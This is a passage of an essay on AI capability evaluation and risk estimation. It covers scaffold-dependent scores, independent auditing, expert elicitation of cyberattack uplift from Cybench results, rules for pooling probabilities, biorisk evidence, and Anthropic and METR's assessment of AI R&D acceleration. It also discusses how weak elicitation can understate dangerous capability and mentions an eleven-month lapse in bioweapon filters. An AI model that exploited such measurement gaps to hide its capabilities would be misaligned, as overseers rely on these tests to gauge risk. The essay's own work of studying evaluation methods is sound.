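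OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report mentioned the single-answer format but not that it might hide a difference between the models, so readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

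### The case for a standard harness

If every evaluator used the same harness and scaffold, much of this reporting would be unnecessary. The scaffold accounted for two-thirds of the variance in the earlier coding budget, which a standard scaffold would remove. Batzner and colleagues cite an older model, LLaMA 65B, that scored 63.7% on the knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another. The three packages that gave Qwen-2.5 different scores on TruthfulQA show the same problem.

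The objection to a standard scaffold is that no scaffold is neutral. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude Opus model and lowered that of another. A standard scaffold would therefore understate what some models can do, and a fault in it would affect every evaluator's score in the same way.

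Whether metrologists have laboratories follow the same procedure depends on the quantity being measured. When institutes compare measurements of mass, they use their own balances and procedures, and agreement is stronger evidence that the results are correct because the methods differ. But some quantities are defined by the method used to measure them. The crude fat in a food, for example, is whatever a specified solvent extracts under specified conditions, so laboratories have to follow the same procedure.

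A ranking of models is more like crude fat, which is defined by the method used to measure it, so a standard harness suits it. A capability threshold concerns what someone could achieve with a given budget and any scaffold, so evaluators should be free to use the best set-up they can find. Evaluators with enough resources would run both. Close agreement on the standard harness would show that their basic measurements are sound, and a remaining gap between their best scores would suggest that they differ in elicitation. ARC Prize already publishes two scores in much this way.

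### Independent auditors

A proposal from May 2026 would have independent organisations run the evaluations that developers publish at launch. A developer would submit its model at least a week before release, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results. If the developer wanted its own tools used, the auditor would run the tests once with those tools and once with a standard set-up, and report both scores. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding, with no dominant funder and no company on an auditor's board.

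Arranging comparisons in advance would stop developers from changing methods between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and later models on all 500, while OpenAI used 477 for some time. Leaving out 23 tasks can raise a score of 70% to 73.4% if the model would have failed all of them. The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997. When its tests change, it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

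With one auditor for each subject, results would be consistent, but there would be no second score to reveal a systematic error. At least two auditors should test some of the same models, and all auditors should take regular proficiency tests on frozen models. A week is also short for agent evaluations. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardened network took a median of almost 43 hours each, not counting the time needed to read the transcripts.

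### Tests that evaluators can't publish

Open comparison is hardest for the most dangerous capabilities. A published test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and its questions could end up in training data. The network agrees that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results, but its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes what they should share in its list of unresolved questions.

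McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports and give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute. The third party would then add a statement to the report. Readers would have to trust the third party, but it could at least check the elicitation and the grading.

Two evaluators who hold the same secret test could also compare results without publishing it. Batzner and colleagues matched questions using short codes computed from the text, and the evaluators could do the same to confirm that their copies are identical. They could then publish pass or fail for each numbered task, so that outsiders could calculate how closely the results agree and see which tasks they differ on. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the questions are any good, so some experts would still need access to the test.

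## From test results to an estimate of risk

Even if all five evaluators agreed that the model can solve 71% of the tasks, a regulator wouldn't know how much risk the model poses. That depends on whether the model can do the same work outside a test, whether someone misuses it or it fails on its own, and how much damage follows. Each of these factors adds uncertainty, often more than the score itself does.

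### The steps from a score to damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to estimate the harm from an AI model, which they developed mainly on cyberattacks. In their approach, the expected damage per year from one scenario is

R = N × a × p × D,

where N is the number of attackers, a is how many attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. An attack has several steps, so p is a product of the probabilities of completing each one.

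Analysts first use past incidents and historical rates to estimate what these quantities would be without AI. They then ask experts how access to a model with a given test result would change each quantity. Analysts call this change the model's uplift.

Suppose ten criminal groups each attack five companies a year. Each attack has a 20% chance of getting into the network, then a 25% chance of producing working malware, then a 40% chance of reaching its goal. On average, one attack a year succeeds, and if a success causes $20 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of producing working malware to 35%, the expected damage rises to $28 million. If the model also lets each group make twice as many attempts, it rises to $56 million. In this invented case, the extra attempts add more expected damage than the extra skill does, but an evaluation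 of malware skills wouldn't measure them.

The method can't cover every scenario, because the types of attacker, target and attack that the researchers consider can be combined in 560 ways. They choose a few combinations that are plausible and representative. The method also starts from a rate without AI, and no such rate exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

As a check, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three falsified ones. This suggests that a reviewer can catch gross errors, but the check involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

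### How experts read a Cybench result

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried out one step of such a model. In their scenario, a cybercrime group has used targeted emails to get into a large American company and has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

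The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to 5½ hours to solve these five. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but none harder. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it in one of two panels and then revised it. The experts did not have to agree.

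The experts put the group's chance of success at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Much of the spread came from a disagreement between the two groups of experts. For a model that could solve a 42-minute puzzle about a flaw in a program's use of memory, the final estimates averaged 41.5% in Group A and 27.7% in Group B. Group A therefore estimated about six times as much uplift over the 25% baseline as Group B.

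Nobody disputed what the model could do in the test, but the groups disagreed about how much it would help criminals. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than solving isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

The study was a small pilot. Only seven experts gave estimates for all the tasks, with 15 minutes for each, and the researchers dropped two who had misread the question. Some experts assumed that the model could solve a task reliably, while others assumed that it had solved the task once. On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The percentages are therefore rough, but the split between the groups is informative because both groups had the same evidence.

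### Which uncertainty dominates

Let g(s) be the risk that experts associate with a score s, and let m be the error in that judgement. The estimated risk is then g(s) + m. A small error e in the score changes g(s) by about e times the slope of g, so if the two errors are independent,

u²(risk) ≈ (slope)² · u²(score) + u²(mapping).

The experts' answers give a rough size for each term. A straight line from a 25% risk for a model that solves nothing to 52.5%, the middle of the 40–65% range, for one that solves everything has a slope of 0.275 points of risk per point of score. The random-effects model gave the five evaluators' consensus score an uncertainty of 4.9 points, which contributes 0.275 × 4.9, or 1.3 points, to the uncertainty in risk. For a model able to solve a two-hour puzzle, five experts' final risk estimates ranged from 30% to 45%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The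 combined uncertainty is √(1.3² + 6.8²), or 6.9 points, and uncertainty in the score accounts for about 4% of the variance.

If the five experts' errors were independent, averaging their estimates would reduce the mapping term to 3.0 points, and the score would then account for about a sixth of the variance. But the errors probably weren't independent, because the members of each group had persuaded one another to accept the same argument. Adding more experts wouldn't resolve whether puzzles resemble real attacks.

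The score can matter more than this where the estimate rises steeply with it. When the hardest solvable puzzle took four hours instead of two, the average estimate of three experts in Group A rose from 39% to 58%. An evaluator who misjudged the model by one level in that range would shift the estimate by more than the experts differed from one another.

Poor elicitation can also make the score term large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. At a slope of 0.275, a 66-point error in the score would move the risk estimate by 18 points. The mapping is therefore the larger source of error only after evaluators have ruled out faults that could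 shift the score that much.

For the complete chain, the number of attempts and the damage usually add still more uncertainty. If each is uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, and including the uncertainty of the malware step hardly changes that. Once the scores roughly agree, further work on them does little to improve the risk estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude from the pilot that more puzzles won't help, and recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies that compare people working with and without a model.

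A capability threshold is set on a test score rather than on an estimate of risk. Whoever set it has already judged how dangerous a model with that score would be, so only the uncertainty in the score matters when comparing a model with the threshold. The judgment about danger is uncertain too, but that uncertainty is hidden in the choice of threshold.

### Combining experts' probabilities

Suppose one expert puts the chance of serious harm at 1% and another at 10%. The linear pool, which NIST's Consensus Builder also offers for laboratory results, averages the probabilities and gives 5.5%. Pooling the odds means taking the geometric mean of p/(1 − p). The odds are 1/99 and 1/9, so

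pooled odds = √(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 1/30,

which is a probability of 3.2%.

The case for the linear pool is that any of the experts might be right, so a lone warning should count. If nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says 10%, the linear pool gives 1%, while pooling the odds gives about three in a million. If one expert says zero, pooling the odds gives zero, even if everyone else gives a high probability.

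The case for pooling odds is that the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose both experts learn of a test result that is five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. If each multiplies their odds by 5 and the odds are then pooled, the result is 14.3%. Pooling first and then multiplying the pooled odds by 5 also gives 14.3%. The linear pool gives 20.3% if the experts update first and 22.5% if they pool first.

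In performance weighting, the organisers ask questions to which they know the answers and the experts don't, then give more weight to experts whose probabilities were accurate. The weighted average would be 2.8% if the first expert received a weight of 0.8, or 8.2% if the second did. The argument for this method is that experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and even physicists have stated uncertainties that were consistently too small. Suitable questions are hard to find for AI. Someone who predicts ordinary cybercrime well may be poor at judging attacks that have never happened, and ten or so questions are too few to measure a person's accuracy well.

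The result also depends on whether averaging or multiplication comes first. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 50% chance. Averaging step by step gives 30% × 30%, or 9%. Multiplying each expert's probabilities first gives 1% and 25%, which average to 13%. Multiplying first keeps each expert's view of the scenario intact. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate narrow steps, so that the combined figures describe no attack that could really happen.

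The linear pool seems the better default for decisions about rare and severe harm, because adding experts who are confident that nothing will go wrong lowers its estimate of the risk the least. Pooled odds are more attractive when all the experts have a good record of calibration.

### The decision for the five evaluators

Now suppose that the capability threshold is 65%. Let p be the probability that the model is above it. If the developer takes no precautions, the expected cost is p times the cost of missing a dangerous model. If it does take them, the expected cost is 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. When a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, precautions are due if kp > 1 − p, which is the same as

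p > 1/(1 + k).

For k = 20, the action level is 1/21, or 4.8%. The table applies this level to four ways of treating E's result, all worked out in earlier sections.

| Treatment of E's result | Estimate (%) | Probability of being above 65% | Precautions due at k = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 54.8 ± 1.5 | About 0% | No |
| Random-effects model | 58.2 ± 4.9 | 8% | Yes |
| Weighted average with scale factor | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 60% | Yes |
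| Taken as a lower bound | 71 ± 1 | Nearly 100% | Yes |

Three of the four methods lead to precautions, but counting the methods is a poor way to decide, since anyone could add another variant to either side. It is better to ask how sure the developer would have to be to go without precautions. If the only choice is between excluding E and taking its result as a bound, the probability that the model is above 65% is the probability that the bound is right, so the developer would have to be more than 95% sure that E's result should be ignored. Logs showing widespread cheating might justify that confidence, but the agreement of A to D would not, since all four had small budgets.

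The random-effects result justifies precautions only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The result also depends on what the threshold is meant to limit. The 8% probability is for the average over evaluators' set-ups, and it rises to 28% for the true result of one new set-up.

More tests cannot determine the ratio of 20 to 1. A developer bears most of the losses from a delayed release, while other people bear most of the harm from an attack, so the two may choose very different values of k. The pooling rule can also change the decision. Averaging the experts' probabilities of 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, which is above the action level, but pooling their odds gives 3.2%, which is below it.

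### Biology: three findings about three quantities

Evidence about whether AI helps amateurs make biological weapons seems to conflict. Models have done very well on written tests and Anthropic has taken precautions, but a trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit to novices.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers. On most published question sets, models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it. The most relevant set, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and models had exceeded that score. Ho and Berg think a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score highly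 ambiguous.

One reason is that the questions can't test manual skill, which people learn by doing. Another is that making a weapon requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Developers often described their other evaluations in too little detail for readers to interpret them. For instance, Anthropic's trial of weapons planning set one threshold at five times a baseline of 25%. That is 125%, which is impossible to reach unless scores could exceed 100%.

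When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The company described this as precautionary, because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. The decision therefore should not be read as a measurement of uplift. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they did not consider the evaluations strong evidence that amateurs could succeed.

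Hong and colleagues' February 2026 trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

| Evidence | Quantity | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | A model's own knowledge, in writing | Above expert level on most |
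| Anthropic's precautions | Whether the company could rule out serious uplift | It could not |
| Trial with 153 novices | Effect of mid-2025 models on novices' laboratory work | No significant difference |

All three can be correct. A model may know more than an expert while a novice using it still can't keep cells alive. The trial is closer to actual harm than the question sets are, so it is better evidence of what novices could do with the models of mid-2025 and should lower estimates of that risk.

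The trial can't show that the uplift was zero, though. If half the participants had AI, 5% of those without it completed the tasks and AI doubled that rate to 10%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. Ho and Berg also point out that laboratory trials can exaggerate uplift if they provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker would. Researchers would also have to run new trials to measure the uplift from newer models.

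These findings don't cover whether an attacker could get the model's help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse in those filters, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The lapse removed a barrier for the contractors using the models but didn't change what the models could do. In a risk model, access is a separate probability that is multiplied by the chance of success, so a strong safeguard can offset a high capability score, and a gap in the safeguard can undo the benefit of a low one.

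### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's safety policy also has a capability threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a single model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in pace, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

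Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

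The two organisations disagreed less about the risk itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

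METR also estimated the pace as of October, using internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. One measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa reports most of the figures below, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds the figure for all developers.

| Quantity | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
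| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| How much faster staff felt they worked, in informal polls | About 12 |

The last row measures something else. A researcher who sets up experiments twelve times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the experiments will produce nothing useful.

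The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that growth has at least doubled. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, that is far above the action level, so best estimates of 1.9, 1.97 and 2 would all lead to the same decision. But with the same relative spread around 1.4, the chance would be only about 4%, just under the action level. The choice of comparison models therefore matters more than the stated uncertainty. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

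On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the report was about a single model and the filing was about a trend.

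There is a good reason to act on expectations, because a measured average lags behind the current pace. If the pace of research rises steadily over a year to double its old rate, the average for that year is only 1.5 times the old rate, so someone who waits for the average to double will act late. But outsiders can check an observed trend more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR withhold forecasts for future models.

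METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment and the policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Readers outside the two organisations can compare these conclusions but can't repeat the reasoning behind them.

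### One number or the whole disagreement

People who want a single number argue that a decision needs one, because a regulator either requires a precaution or doesn't. Officials who receive five estimates will combine them anyway, perhaps without explaining how. A published number with a published rule lets others check the decision. Murray and colleagues give aviation as a model. American regulators require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

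Risk estimates given in words are harder to compare with a number. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from those labels whether the risk is above or below 4.8%.

The opposing view is that an aggregate hides the disagreement that regulators most need to see. In the August report, for example, "less than a factor of 2" accurately summarized the central estimate but left out how close it was to 2 and how plausible a higher figure seemed. In the malware study, averaging the two groups would hide their disagreement about whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks, a question further research could answer.

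The size of the disagreement also affects whether another study is worthwhile. Suppose the experts who gave 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. At the average of 5.5%, the developer should take precautions, with an expected loss of 0.945 false alarms. If a study could show which expert was right before the decision, the developer would skip precautions at 1%, with an expected loss of 0.2, and take them at 10%, with an expected loss of 0.9. The average loss would then be 0.55, so the study is worth up to 0.395 false alarms. If both experts had said 5.5%, the aggregate would be the same, but a study to decide between them would be worth nothing.

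Both sides are right, but about different stages. The decision needs one probability, and the people responsible should fix the pooling rule and the cost ratio before they see the estimates, so that nobody can choose a rule to get the answer they prefer. They should then publish each estimate with its reasons and state whether another reasonable rule would have reversed the decision. Regulators need to see in full any evidence that developers withhold from the public.

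For the five evaluators, this would mean taking precautions now and publishing all four probabilities, which range from about 0% to nearly 100%. If excluding E and trusting it seem equally reasonable, there is an even chance that the precautions are unnecessary. Finding out which is right would then be worth up to half the cost of unnecessary precautions, probably far more than the cost of rerunning E's test and reading the transcripts.
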